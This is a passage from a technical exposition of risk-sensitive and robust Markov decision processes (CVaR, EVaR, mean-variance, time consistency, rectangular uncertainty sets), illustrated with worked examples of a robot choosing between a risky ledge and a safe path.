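The agent's effective aversion to risk shrinks with every step. Suppose a robot with $\beta = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ reaches a single ledge after $t$ steps, and the run ends there. If $t$ is 6 or less, $\beta_t$ is above the switching point of 0.0103 and the robot takes the path. If $t$ is 7 or more, $\beta_t$ is below that point and the robot takes the ledge, even though only the arrival time has changed.

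Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe a 1976 example by Stratton Jaquette in which the optimal policy changes over time even with an infinite horizon. Every second step, the agent chooses between two gambles. The riskier one gives a reward of 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the safer one gives 1 with probability 90% and 5 with probability 10%. Let $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 1/2$. At the first choice, the certainty equivalent is 0.68 for the riskier gamble and 1.10 for the safer one. By the second choice, the effective $\beta$ has dropped to $\beta\gamma^2 = 1/4$, and the certainty equivalents are 1.52 for the riskier gamble and 1.26 for the safer one. The optimal policy is to choose the safer gamble the first time and the riskier one every time after that.

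The agent's risk aversion fades over time because discounting makes later gambles smaller in present terms, and an agent with exponential utility is nearly risk-neutral towards small gambles. This is undesirable for safety, since a fall does as much damage at step 50 as at step 1. Planning remains feasible if the planner adds the time, or equivalently the current $\beta_t$, to the state. Jaquette proved that with finitely many states the best policy eventually stops changing.

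A designer can avoid the drift by holding $\beta$ fixed and applying the certainty equivalent afresh at each step:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Bigl\{ r(s,a) - \frac{\gamma}{\beta} \log \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{-\beta V(s')} \Bigr\}.$$

In Jaquette's example, this agent plays the cautious gamble every time, but $V$ is no longer the certainty equivalent of the discounted return. Without discounting, the two versions are the same.

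### Conditional value at risk

It is hard to say in advance what $\beta$ a designer should choose. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) has a parameter with a plainer meaning. It is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. On the last ledge with $\alpha = 5\%$, the worst 5% of runs consist of the 2% that end in a fall and another 3% that succeed, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{5\%} = \frac{0.02 \times (-100) + 0.03 \times 10}{0.05} = -34.$$

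The path has a CVaR of 6 at every level. For $\alpha$ of at least 2%, the ledge's CVaR is $10 - 2.2/\alpha$, which exceeds 6 only when $\alpha$ is above 55%. At the 5% level, taking the path on both stretches scores 12, and no other plan scores above −28.

CVaR is not an expected utility, so the agent can't simply maximise the average of some function of the return. But it is the highest value of a formula that contains one:

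$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_{\eta} \Bigl\{ \eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\eta - G)_+\bigr] \Bigr\}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a threshold and $(\eta - G)_+$ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return falls below the threshold, or 0 if it doesn't. The best $\eta$ is the return at the upper edge of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. On the ledge it is 10, so the expected shortfall is $0.02 \times 110 = 2.2$ and the formula again gives $10 - 2.2/0.05 = -34$.

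Bäuerle and Ott used this formula in *Markov Decision Processes with Average‐Value‐at‐Risk criteria* (2011) to reduce the problem to an ordinary MDP. Average value at risk is another name for CVaR. For a fixed $\eta$, the agent only has to minimise its expected shortfall below $\eta$, which it can do by adding the reward collected so far to the state. The planner solves this enlarged problem for each candidate $\eta$ and keeps the one with the highest score.

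Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) try to remove the method's practical drawbacks in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*. Learning is slow because the agent's only feedback is a penalty at the end for any shortfall. In a discounted run with no last step, that penalty never comes. The Bellman equation then has no reward term, so value iteration that starts at 0 everywhere stays at 0. The original method converges to the right answer only if the first guess has a particular shape.

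They credit the agent at each step with the reduction in its shortfall. Suppose the threshold is 16 and there is no discounting. A robot that earns 10 on the first stretch reduces its shortfall from 16 to 6 and gets a credit of 10. If it then earns another 10, it gets a credit of only 6, because the other 4 lies above the threshold. If it falls instead, the shortfall rises from 6 to 106 and the credit is −100. The credits in a run add up to the initial shortfall minus the final one, so the best policy for a given threshold is unchanged.

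With this change, value iteration converges from any bounded starting guess, and so does a form of Q-learning if it tries every action in every state often enough. One run of either algorithm covers all thresholds, and therefore all values of $\alpha$.

The remaining approximation comes from rounding the shortfall to a grid. With rewards between −10 and 0, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a grid of 5,000 values, the error is guaranteed to be at most about 7 at $\alpha = 5\%$ and about 36 at $\alpha = 1\%$, on returns that range from −100 to 0. This bound is loose, particularly for the rare events that matter most. In Muni and colleagues' experiment, set in a small gridworld with craters that damage a robot, the computed upper and lower bounds moved closer together as the rounding grid became finer. They tested only problems small enough to store the values in a table.

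### Entropic value at risk

Entropic value at risk (EVaR) combines the two measures above. Like CVaR, it takes a level $\alpha$, but it builds its score from the certainty equivalents of exponential utility:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(G) = \sup_{\beta > 0} \Bigl\{ \mathrm{CE}_\beta(G) + \frac{\log \alpha}{\beta} \Bigr\}.$$

Since $\alpha$ is below 1, the second term is negative, and it lowers the expression in braces most when $\beta$ is small. A larger $\beta$ brings that term closer to zero but lowers the certainty equivalent. For every $\beta$, the expression is a lower bound on the CVaR at the same level, and EVaR is the tightest of these bounds. EVaR approaches the expected return as $\alpha$ approaches 1 and the worst possible return as $\alpha$ approaches 0.

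The bound can be loose. On the last ledge at 5%, the best $\beta$ is about 0.052, where the certainty equivalent is −28 and the second term is −57. The EVaR is therefore about −85, compared with a CVaR of −34. A designer who switches from CVaR to EVaR and keeps $\alpha$ at 5% gets a much more cautious agent.

EVaR is easier to plan with than CVaR, for which the best action generally depends on the reward collected so far. To optimise EVaR at a chosen risk level, the agent solves an exponential-utility problem for each $\beta$, which doesn't require it to track its collected reward, and then picks the $\beta$ with the highest score. Su proves that for undiscounted total reward the resulting policy always takes the same action in the same state, and gives a Q-learning algorithm that converges to the optimal values.

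### Mean and variance

Investors have long balanced a portfolio's average return against its variance, an approach Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952. The corresponding aim in an MDP is to maximise the expected return while keeping the variance below a limit, or to maximise the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Both versions discourage unusually good returns as well as unusually bad ones.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, warn that an agent limiting the variance of its total reward may seek losses after early luck to keep the total close to the mean. In one of their examples, an agent can stop with 0 or play on. If it plays on, it receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the variance must be zero, the best policy is to play on and choose 1 if the first reward was 0, but 0 if the first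 reward was 1, so that the total is always 1. Always choosing 1 as the second reward would give a total of 1 or 2, which is never worse and is better half the time, but the limit on variance rules this out.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that finding the best policy is also *NP-hard*, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their proof builds an MDP from a list of numbers $r_1, \dots, r_n$. With probability one half, the run ends at once with a return of 0. Otherwise the agent passes through $n$ states, and in the $i$-th it chooses between a reward of $r_i$ and a reward of $-r_i$. The variance is zero only if the chosen rewards add up to exactly 0, which requires splitting the numbers into two groups with equal sums. This is easy for 1, 2 and 3, but for long lists of large numbers it is a standard NP-hard problem, so even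 deciding whether a policy with zero variance exists is NP-hard.

The difficulty depends on the size of the rewards. If they are all small integers, the running total can take only a limited number of values, and the planner can add it to the state. Mannor and Tsitsiklis then work with the means of $G$ and $G^2$, which are both linear in the probabilities of the possible final totals. Linear programming can find which pairs of means are achievable, and the variance follows from $\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}[G^2] - (\mathbb{E}[G])^2$. This gives an approximate trade-off curve between mean and variance in reasonable time. If the policy may depend only on the state and the time, the problem stays hard even when every reward is 0, 1 or −1. Letting the agent see its running total therefore makes planning easier, and it also improves the policy.

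*Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the mean-variance problem with a fixed number of steps as still lacking an efficient method, and proposes a new one. The mean-variance objective is less useful for safety than CVaR because making a good outcome better can lower its score, which cannot happen with CVaR.

### One measure for the whole return, or one at every step

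Each measure so far, except exponential utility with a fixed $\beta$, scores the total return of a run as seen from the start. An agent that recalculates the score partway through the run may therefore prefer a different plan from the one it started with.

Suppose that before the robot reaches the last stretch, it has a 5% chance of a breakdown, which carries a reward of −200. After the repair it carries on. At the start, it plans to maximise its CVaR at 5%. The worst 5% of runs are exactly those with a breakdown, because a fall without one gives only −100. Their average return is $-200 + 7.8 = -192.2$ if the robot takes the ledge afterwards and −194 if it takes the path, so the best plan is to take the ledge after a breakdown. But if the robot recomputes the 5% CVaR for the remaining stretch once a breakdown has happened, the ledge scores −34 and the path scores 6. It therefore abandons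 the plan and takes the path, even though the plan already allowed for the breakdown.

A measure is *time consistent* if this can't happen. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) gives the usual definition. For rewards, it requires that if two plans have the same immediate reward, and the first scores at least as well as the second in every situation that could come next, then the first also scores at least as well now. The robot example violates this rule because the path scores better after a breakdown and the two plans can be identical without one, but the plan with the ledge scores better at the start.

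Shapiro (2008), in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, requires that decisions not depend on states that can no longer occur. The plan to take the ledge violates this requirement. It makes sense only because the runs without a breakdown are all better, which puts every run with a breakdown in the worst 5%. The planner then optimises the average within that group, which makes it risk-neutral there. Someone worried about safety might well prefer the robot's revised choice to its original plan.

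*Controlled Markov Chains with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs* (2015) concludes that problems with most measures in the standard "coherent" class, which includes CVaR, are not time consistent. Undiscounted exponential utility is an exception because past rewards cancel out of every comparison.

One remedy is for the robot to commit to its original plan. It keeps the threshold $\eta$ that it chose at the start, tracks its accumulated reward, and never recalculates the CVaR. Osogami and Morimura show that an agent that instead always switches to the latest best plan can be guaranteed a higher total cost than it would have under some other policy.

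The other remedy is to change the objective. *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009), by Andrzej Ruszczyński, applies a risk measure at every step to the value of what comes next. With CVaR as the measure, the Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s) = \max_a\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\bigl[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s') \,\bigr],$$

where the randomness is in the next state $s'$. The agent plans backwards as usual, doesn't need to remember past rewards, and has no reason to change its mind. Under mild conditions, every time-consistent measure has this nested form, with some one-step risk measure inside another.

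However, the resulting number is hard to interpret, because a CVaR of a CVaR is not the average of the worst 5% of anything. In *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian report that many managers they spoke with find such scores too cautious, because the caution compounds over time.

Applying CVaR at each step can compound its caution a great deal. Suppose an agent faces ten jobs in a row, each of which earns 10 with probability 95% and loses 10 with probability 5%. The expected return is 90, and the average over the worst 5% of runs is about 55. The step-by-step CVaR at 5% is −100, as if all ten jobs were sure to fail, although the chance of all ten failing is about one in ten trillion. An agent with this objective would rather lose 9 per job for certain than take the jobs.

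But Iancu and colleagues prove that repeating a measure at every step does not always make it more cautious, and the two ledges bear them out. For the plan of taking the ledge twice, the whole-return CVaR at 5% is −71.1. Step by step, the second ledge is worth −34, so surviving the first is worth $10 - 34 = -24$, and the score at the start is

$$\frac{0.02 \times (-100) + 0.03 \times (-24)}{0.05} = -54.4.$$

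The whole-return score is lower because a fall on either ledge puts a run among the worst 5%, and runs with a fall make up 3.96 of those five percentage points. The example also contradicts Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz's remark that, without discounting, the two approaches are equivalent for their whole family of measures, which includes CVaR. The equivalence holds for exponential utility but not for CVaR.

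Researchers disagree about which version to use. Muni and colleagues prefer the whole-return measure because it describes the risk that people care about. They also warn against mixing the two versions, as some algorithms do by learning the full distribution of returns and then picking, in each state, the action whose remaining return has the best CVaR. They cite a result by Lim and Malik that the policy this produces is optimal for neither version.

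Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel, in *Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming*, instead favour planning step by step with the risk measure as a rule of thumb, then checking whether the finished policy meets the original requirement. In their example, an agent makes two choices and ends with −1, 1 or 10. The goal is the highest average return with at least a 50% chance of a positive one. The best policy averages 1.32. If the 50% chance must instead hold in each state the agent might reach after its first choice, the best average is 1.29. Both policies sometimes choose at random. Without random choices, the averages are 1.12 and 0.92, so this consistency lowers the average return by 2% with random choices and 18% without them.

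## How does a robust MDP plan when transition probabilities are uncertain?

The agent in a robust MDP has an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ instead of a single table of transition probabilities, and it looks for the policy with the highest expected return under the least favourable table in the set:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}[G],$$

where $\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}[G]$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ when the transition probabilities are $P$.

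Researchers usually describe this as a contest between the agent and an imagined opponent, which much of the literature calls nature. The agent commits to a policy, and nature then picks the probabilities in $\mathcal{U}$ that make the expected return as low as possible. The opponent is a device for calculating a policy's worst-case expected return, so using it doesn't require believing that the world is hostile. Nature can choose the probability that a robot falls, but not whether it falls on a particular run.

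Suppose the engineer knows only that the chance of a fall on each ledge is between 1% and 3%. On the last stretch, the ledge is worth $10 - 110p$ if the chance of a fall is $p$, so the opponent picks 3% and the ledge is worth 6.7. This is more than the path's 6, so the robot takes the ledge. If the range is 1% to 5%, the worst case is 4.5 and the robot takes the path. A planner that used the midpoint of that range, 3%, would take the ledge.

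The robot again plans both stretches by working backwards. With the range 1% to 3%, the halfway point has a worst-case value of 6.7. At the start, the ledge is worth $0.97 \times (10 + 6.7) - 0.03 \times 100 \approx 13.2$ and the path is worth $6 + 6.7 = 12.7$, so the robot takes the ledge twice. With the range 1% to 5%, the halfway point is worth 6. At the start, the ledge is worth $0.95 \times 16 - 5 = 10.2$ and the path is worth 12, so the robot takes the path twice.

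### Rectangularity

In these calculations, the opponent can set the fall rate on each ledge separately. Most planning methods for robust MDPs depend on an assumption of this kind, called rectangularity, which has two main forms.

A set is *(s,a)-rectangular* if the opponent can choose separately for every state and action. Each pair has its own set $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ of possible distributions over next states, and $\mathcal{U}$ contains every combination of them:

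$$\mathcal{U} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{U}_{s,a}.$$

The term "rectangular" describes the shape of the set. If the fall rates on the two ledges can each lie anywhere between 1% and 5%, the possible pairs fill a square. If the engineer knows that both ledges have the same fall rate, the possible pairs lie only on the square's diagonal, so the set is no longer rectangular.

A set is *s-rectangular* if the opponent can choose transition probabilities separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may depend on each other. Suppose the last stretch offers a left ledge and a right ledge, and the wind makes one safer when it makes the other more dangerous. The fall rate is $q$ on the left and $6\% - q$ on the right, where $q$ lies between 1% and 5%, so the opponent can raise the fall rate on one ledge only by lowering it on the other.

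*Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, a review by Ou and Bi (2024), explains the difference between (s,a)-rectangular and s-rectangular sets by what the opponent knows when it chooses the transition probabilities. With an (s,a)-rectangular set, the opponent can see the agent's action and then choose the worst probabilities for it. With an s-rectangular set, it has to fix the probabilities for all actions in a state before the agent acts. In a small example by Suilen and colleagues, the agent can expect 75 if the opponent doesn't see the action and only 55 if it does.

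When the uncertainty links different states, as when two ledges are known to be equally dangerous, neither form holds and planning is much harder in general.

### Where the method came from

Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, posed the max-min problem and solved it with a form of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. They also solved the optimistic version, which assumes the best probabilities for the agent instead of the worst. According to Ou and Bi, Satia and Lave set upper and lower limits on each probability and solved linear programs at every iteration. White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov decision processes with imprecise transition probabilities*, allowed any finite number of linear inequalities on the transition probabilities for each state and action, which suits statistical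 confidence limits.

Givan, Leach and Dean (1997), in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, returned to simple upper and lower limits, for rewards as well as probabilities, in models now called interval MDPs. They also showed that a planner can merge several similar states into one and use the intervals to cover the differences between them. The journal version, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), points out that interval MDPs are a special case that is efficient to solve, because the planner can sort the next states by value instead of running a linear program.

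The modern theory dates from 2005, when Garud Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui published similar results. Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* shows that under rectangularity the main tools of ordinary MDPs carry over, including the Bellman equation, deterministic policies, and value and policy iteration. Nilim and El Ghaoui proved that it doesn't matter whether the agent or the opponent commits first, and showed how to use uncertainty sets based on statistical measures of distance with almost no extra computation.

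Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem extended the theory to s-rectangular sets in 2013. They showed that the best policy for such sets may have to choose actions at random, and that the problem is NP-hard without any rectangularity. Grand-Clément credits them with the name "s-rectangular", though a 2007 thesis by Yann Le Tallec had already used "state-rectangular".

### The robust Bellman equation

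When the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular and the horizon is fixed and finite, there is no future reward to consider at the last step. For each action, the opponent therefore picks the distribution in $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ with the lowest expected reward for that step. The agent takes the action with the highest worst-case expected reward.

One step earlier, the opponent can do harm in two ways. It can make bad next states more likely, and it can make things go worse after each of them. The later values enter the total with weights $\gamma P(s' \mid s,a)$, which are never negative, so lowering a later value never helps the agent. Rectangularity lets the opponent push all later values to their minimum at once and still choose freely in the current state. The agent can therefore represent everything that follows state $s'$ by a single number, its worst-case value $v(s')$. The same reasoning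 applies at every earlier step and leads to the robust Bellman equation:

$$v(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{U}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\bigl[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\,\bigr].$$

This equation differs from the ordinary one only in the minimum over $p$. Without rectangularity, the worst-case probabilities for one state might be incompatible with those for another. The equation would then combine worst cases that can't occur together, and its value could be too low.

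For runs with no last step, the equation still has exactly one solution if $\gamma$ is below 1. If two guesses $v$ and $w$ differ by at most $d$ in any state, then for a given action and distribution $p$, the sums they produce on the right-hand side differ by at most $\gamma d$, because the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the minimum over $p$ can't widen this gap, because if every number in one list is within $\gamma d$ of its counterpart in another, the smallest numbers in the two lists are also within $\gamma d$ of each other. The same is true of the maximum over actions. Each pass therefore multiplies the largest difference by at most $\gamma$, as in an ordinary MDP.

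This is why robust value iteration works. It has five steps:

1. Choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and start with any guess for $v$, such as 0 in every state.
2. For each state and action, find the distribution in $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ that gives the lowest expected value under the current guess.
3. Set the new value of each state to the highest of these worst-case figures among its actions.
4. If any value has changed by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, go back to step 2.
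5. Otherwise stop, and in each state take the action with the highest worst-case figure.

Grand-Clément proves that when the algorithm stops, every value is within $\varepsilon$ of the true solution and the policy's worst-case value is within $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of the best possible. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the algorithm stops once no value changes by more than 0.001, and the policy's worst-case value is at most 0.18 below the best possible.

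The equation lets the opponent choose new probabilities on every visit to a state, whereas a real ledge may have one fixed fall rate. Nilim and El Ghaoui prove that this difference does not change the value for discounted runs with no last step. Once the agent has settled on a policy that depends only on the current state, the opponent faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are distributions and its aim is a low return. Some fixed choice in each state is optimal in such an MDP, so the opponent gains nothing by varying its choice between visits. In runs with a fixed number of steps it may gain something, and the computed value is then a cautious estimate. With discounting, the gap between this estimate and the value under fixed probabilities shrinks towards zero as runs get longer.

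Planning needs more care when runs are undiscounted and end at an unpredictable time. If the lift's probability of arriving at each step could be anywhere from 0 to 1%, the opponent picks 0 and the robot waits forever. Suilen and colleagues explain that planners often avoid such cases by assuming that each transition is possible either under every member of the set or under none.

### When choosing at random helps

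With an (s,a)-rectangular set, the agent never needs to choose actions at random. If it mixes several actions in a state, the opponent can minimise the value of each one separately, so the mixture's value is an average of the actions' worst-case values. That average can't exceed the highest worst-case value, so the agent does at least as well by always taking the action with that value.

The two ledges in the wind show why this fails for s-rectangular sets. The left ledge is worth $10 - 110q$, and the right ledge is worth $10 - 110(0.06 - q) = 3.4 + 110q$. If the robot always goes left, the opponent sets $q$ to 5% and the robot gets 4.5 on average. If it always goes right, the opponent sets $q$ to 1% and the result is again 4.5. But if it tosses a coin, its expected return is

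$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10 - 110q) + \tfrac{1}{2}(3.4 + 110q) = 6.7,$$

whatever the wind does. This is better than the path's 6, while either ledge on its own is worse. If the opponent could see the result of the coin toss before setting the wind, the robot would be back to 4.5 and should take the path.

The Bellman equation for s-rectangular sets therefore has to search over mixtures of actions:

$$v(s) = \max_{\pi(\cdot \mid s)}\; \min_{P_s \in \mathcal{U}_s}\; \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P_s(s' \mid a)\,\bigl[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\,\bigr].$$

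Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $P_s$ specifies the transition distributions for all actions in that state together. Convergence follows by the same argument, but each update now requires solving a small two-player game. The best mixture can involve irrational probabilities even when the inputs are simple. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and two actions where the agent should take one action with probability $\sqrt{3} - 1$, or about 73%. The number of actions the agent has to mix is limited, and two are always enough if a single unknown number determines all the transition probabilities in a state, as $q$ does here.

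Finding the worst-case probabilities and giving them to an ordinary planner may not produce a robust policy. In the wind example, the worst case for the agent's best policy is $q = 3\%$, where both ledges are worth 6.7. An ordinary planner would be indifferent between them and might always go left, which would be worth less if $q$ were 5%. The coin toss is also optimal at 3%, but it is the only choice that secures 6.7 at every $q$. One practical drawback of random choices, Grand-Clément notes, is that in medicine it may be hard to explain to practitioners why a random number should help decide a treatment.

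These results for s-rectangular sets also require the set to be convex, meaning any blend of two possible tables is also possible. Otherwise the agent may gain by learning during the run. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other never does, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Each choice takes two steps. With $\gamma$ again set to 0.9, an agent that tosses a coin every time has an expected return of 2.37. If it tosses a coin only for the first choice and then sticks with the action that it has learned leads to the reward, its expected return is 4.29.

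If the set also contains every blend of the two tables, the opponent can make both actions succeed half the time. Then there is nothing to learn, and the best guaranteed return falls back to 2.37. Adding blends for mathematical convenience can therefore make planning much more pessimistic. This problem doesn't arise with an (s,a)-rectangular set, because the results hold without convexity.

### Finding the worst probabilities

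In step 2 of robust value iteration, the planner solves a minimisation problem for every state and action on every pass. The solution method depends on the shape of $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$. Designers usually build this set around a nominal distribution $\hat{p}$, their best estimate, and use the available data to choose the set's size.

Suppose an action has three possible next states with values of 10, 6 and 0, where each value includes the immediate reward and the discount. The nominal probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the expected value is $7 + 1.2 + 0 = 8.2$.

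**Intervals.** Each probability has its own lower and upper limit. The planner first gives every next state its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability to the worst state until it reaches its upper limit, then to the next worst, and so on. If each probability can differ from its nominal value by up to 0.1, the lower limits are 0.6, 0.1 and 0, which leaves 0.3 to assign. The worst state gets 0.2, which brings it to its upper limit, and the middle state gets the remaining 0.1. The resulting probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, with an expected value of 7.2.

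**L1 balls.** The L1 distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities:

$$\lVert p - \hat{p} \rVert_1 = \sum_{s'} |p(s') - \hat{p}(s')|.$$

The set contains every distribution within a given distance, or budget, of the nominal one. Probability moved from one state to another counts twice against the budget, because one probability falls and the other rises. With a budget of 0.2, the opponent can move 0.1. It does the most harm by moving it from the best state to the worst, which lowers the expected value by $0.1 \times (10 - 0) = 1$, from 8.2 to 7.2. With a budget of 1.6, the opponent could move 0.8, taking all 0.7 from the best state and 0.1 from the middle one, which would lower the expected value to 0.6.

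**Kullback–Leibler balls.** The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance between distributions by the ratios of their probabilities:

$$D(p \,\|\, \hat{p}) = \sum_{s'} p(s') \log \frac{p(s')}{\hat{p}(s')}.$$

It is zero when the distributions are equal, but it isn't a distance in the strict sense, because swapping $p$ and $\hat{p}$ changes the result. The set contains every $p$ with a divergence of at most $\kappa$. Nilim and El Ghaoui reduce the minimisation to a search over a single number. If the limit on the divergence is what stops the opponent from doing more harm, the worst distribution has the form

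$$p(s') = \frac{\hat{p}(s')\, e^{-z(s')/\lambda}}{\sum_{s''} \hat{p}(s'')\, e^{-z(s'')/\lambda}},$$

where $z(s')$ is the value of next state $s'$. The factor $e^{-z/\lambda}$ shifts probability towards low values, and a smaller $\lambda$ shifts more. The planner finds the right $\lambda$ by bisection, repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie until the divergence equals $\kappa$. For $\kappa = 0.05$, it arrives at a $\lambda$ of about 11.5 and an expected value of about 7.12.

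| Set | Value 10 | Value 6 | Value 0 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal distribution only | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 8.20 |
| Intervals, ±0.1 each | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 7.20 |
| L1 ball, budget 0.2 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 7.20 |
| KL ball, κ = 0.05 | 0.573 | 0.232 | 0.195 | 7.12 |

Intervals and the L1 ball give the same answer here, but they differ when there are more next states. With ten next states at a nominal probability of 0.1 each, intervals of ±0.1 let the opponent move all the probability of the five best states to the five worst, which is half of the total. An L1 budget of 0.2 still lets it move only 0.1. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that intervals can represent statistical uncertainty very poorly and lead to very conservative policies.

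The choice of set also affects safety because some sets exclude outcomes that have zero probability in the nominal model. A KL ball defined by $D(p \,\|\, \hat{p})$ excludes them because giving such an outcome any positive probability makes the divergence infinite. If the robot never fell in testing and the engineer records a fall rate of 0, the planner will ignore falls however large the ball is. An L1 ball includes distributions in which the robot can fall, unless the designer rules them out. A ball defined by the reversed divergence $D(\hat{p} \,\|\, p)$ also includes them. Nilim and El Ghaoui use this divergence too, and it arises when the set contains all distributions that fit the data well enough.

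The ledge has only two outcomes, so each of the three sets is a range of fall rates. Around a nominal rate of 2%, an L1 budget of 0.02 gives a range of 1% to 3%, and a KL ball with $\kappa = 0.0022$ gives about 1.1% to 3%.

### What the worst-case value guarantees

If the true probabilities lie in the uncertainty set, the agent's true expected return is at least the worst-case value the planner computed, because the minimum over a set can't be higher than the value at any of its members. If the robot takes the ledge twice, its expected return is at least 13.2 for any fall rates between 1% and 3%.

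The planner is risk-neutral, so its guarantee covers only the average over many runs. With a 3% chance of falling on each ledge, the robot still has a 5.9% chance of falling on one of the two.

The guarantee also doesn't mean that the robust policy will do better than the ordinary one. For the range 1% to 5%, the robust plan is to take the path twice. The table compares this plan with that of a risk-neutral robot, which uses the midpoint of 3% and takes the ledge twice.

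| True fall rate | Ledge twice | Path twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.7 | 12 |
| 2% | 15.4 | 12 |
| 3% | 13.2 | 12 |
| 4% | 11.0 | 12 |
| 5% | 8.8 | 12 |

The robust plan is worse at any fall rate below about 3.5%, which is more than half of the range. The planner still chooses it because it compares plans only by their worst cases, regardless of how likely each fall rate is. An engineer who thinks 2% is far more likely than 5% can express this only by choosing a narrower set.

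If the true probabilities lie outside the set, the guarantee no longer applies. A robot that plans with the range 1% to 3% takes the ledge twice, and at a true fall rate of 4% its expected value is only 11.0 instead of the 13.2 the planner computed. Being outside the set isn't always harmful, since at a true rate of 0.5% the same robot's expected value would be about 18.9.

In practice, the designer usually estimates the set of possible transition probabilities from data and can't be certain that it contains the true ones. Grand-Clément shows that if the method of building the set captures the true probabilities for 95% of the datasets it might receive, the computed value is a lower limit on the true expected return with a probability of at least 95%. A rough set can still be useful without such a guarantee. In a path-planning example by Nilim and El Ghaoui, the robust strategy had a much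 better worst case even when they only crudely guessed the level of uncertainty.

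## What if the uncertain probabilities are linked, and how hard is the planning problem?

Rectangularity lets the opponent choose the worst transition probabilities for every state at the same time. If those worst cases can't all occur together, the planner guards against an impossible combination, and its policy is more cautious than it needs to be. This is a major reason people complain that robust policies are too cautious. Accounting for the links between states avoids the problem but usually makes planning much harder.

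### When the worst cases exclude each other

Suppose the first ledge faces west and the second faces east, so that any wind makes one more dangerous and the other safer. The fall rate is $q$ on the first ledge and $6\% - q$ on the second, where $q$ lies between 1% and 5%. A rectangular set has to include every combination of the two ranges, even 5% on both ledges. In that worst case, taking the ledge twice is worth only 8.8, so the robot takes the path twice and gets 12. With the link, taking the ledge twice is worth

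$$13.4 - 3.4q - 110q^2,$$

which is at least 12.96 for every possible $q$. The rectangular planner therefore rejects a plan with a higher expected return than the path in any wind.

Some links don't change the guarantee. If rain makes both ledges wet and they always have the same fall rate, between 1% and 5%, then both rates can be 5% at once, so every fixed plan has the same worst case with or without the link. Rectangularity makes the guarantee too pessimistic when the conditions that make one state worse make another better, or when only a few states can be bad at once.

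The windy ledges also show why planning backwards can fail. On its own, the second ledge is worth 4.5 at worst and the path is worth 6, so planning with the robust Bellman equation leads to the path at the halfway point. But the plan with the best guarantee from the start, out of the four, takes the ledge there. The best action at the halfway point depends on whether the run began there, and an equation with one value per state can't represent that.

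Grand-Clément proves a related result for compact convex sets in models with at least two states and two actions. (A compact set is bounded and includes its boundary.) If the set is s-rectangular, then for any rewards and discount factor, some policy is optimal for every starting distribution. If it isn't, there are rewards and a discount factor for which no such policy exists.

### Learning during a run

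When probabilities are linked, the agent may also learn something useful during the run. The earlier agent that didn't know which of its two actions leads to the reward raised its guarantee from 2.37 to 4.29 by learning from its first attempt. By Grand-Clément's formulas, learning multiplies the guarantee by $1 + \gamma^2$, which nearly doubles it for a far-sighted agent. In that example, the link is within a single state, where the same unknown fact governs both actions on every visit.

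Another of Grand-Clément's examples links two states, A and B. At each step the agent guesses which comes next. The reward is −1 for a wrong guess, while a correct guess earns 1 if the state changes and 0 if it stays the same. The next state is A with an unknown probability $p$, which is the same in both states and doesn't depend on the guess.

The best policy that ignores the past guesses "no change" two thirds of the time. It loses 1/3 per step on average whatever $p$ is, so its expected return is −3.33 at $\gamma = 0.9$. A better policy does the same for two steps and then always bets on the state it saw after the first step. If $p$ is close to 0 or 1, this bet is almost always right. The worst case is $p = 1/2$, where its expected return is −2.66.

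In both examples the past is evidence about the unknown probabilities, so the best policy may depend on the whole history. Grand-Clément shows that the agent can get arbitrarily close to the best guarantee by using its history for a limited number of steps and then following a fixed rule. The argument requires more steps the closer the agent must get.

### Why evaluating a single policy can be NP-hard

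Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case return of one given policy can be NP-hard. As with the mean-variance problem, no known algorithm always does this in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.
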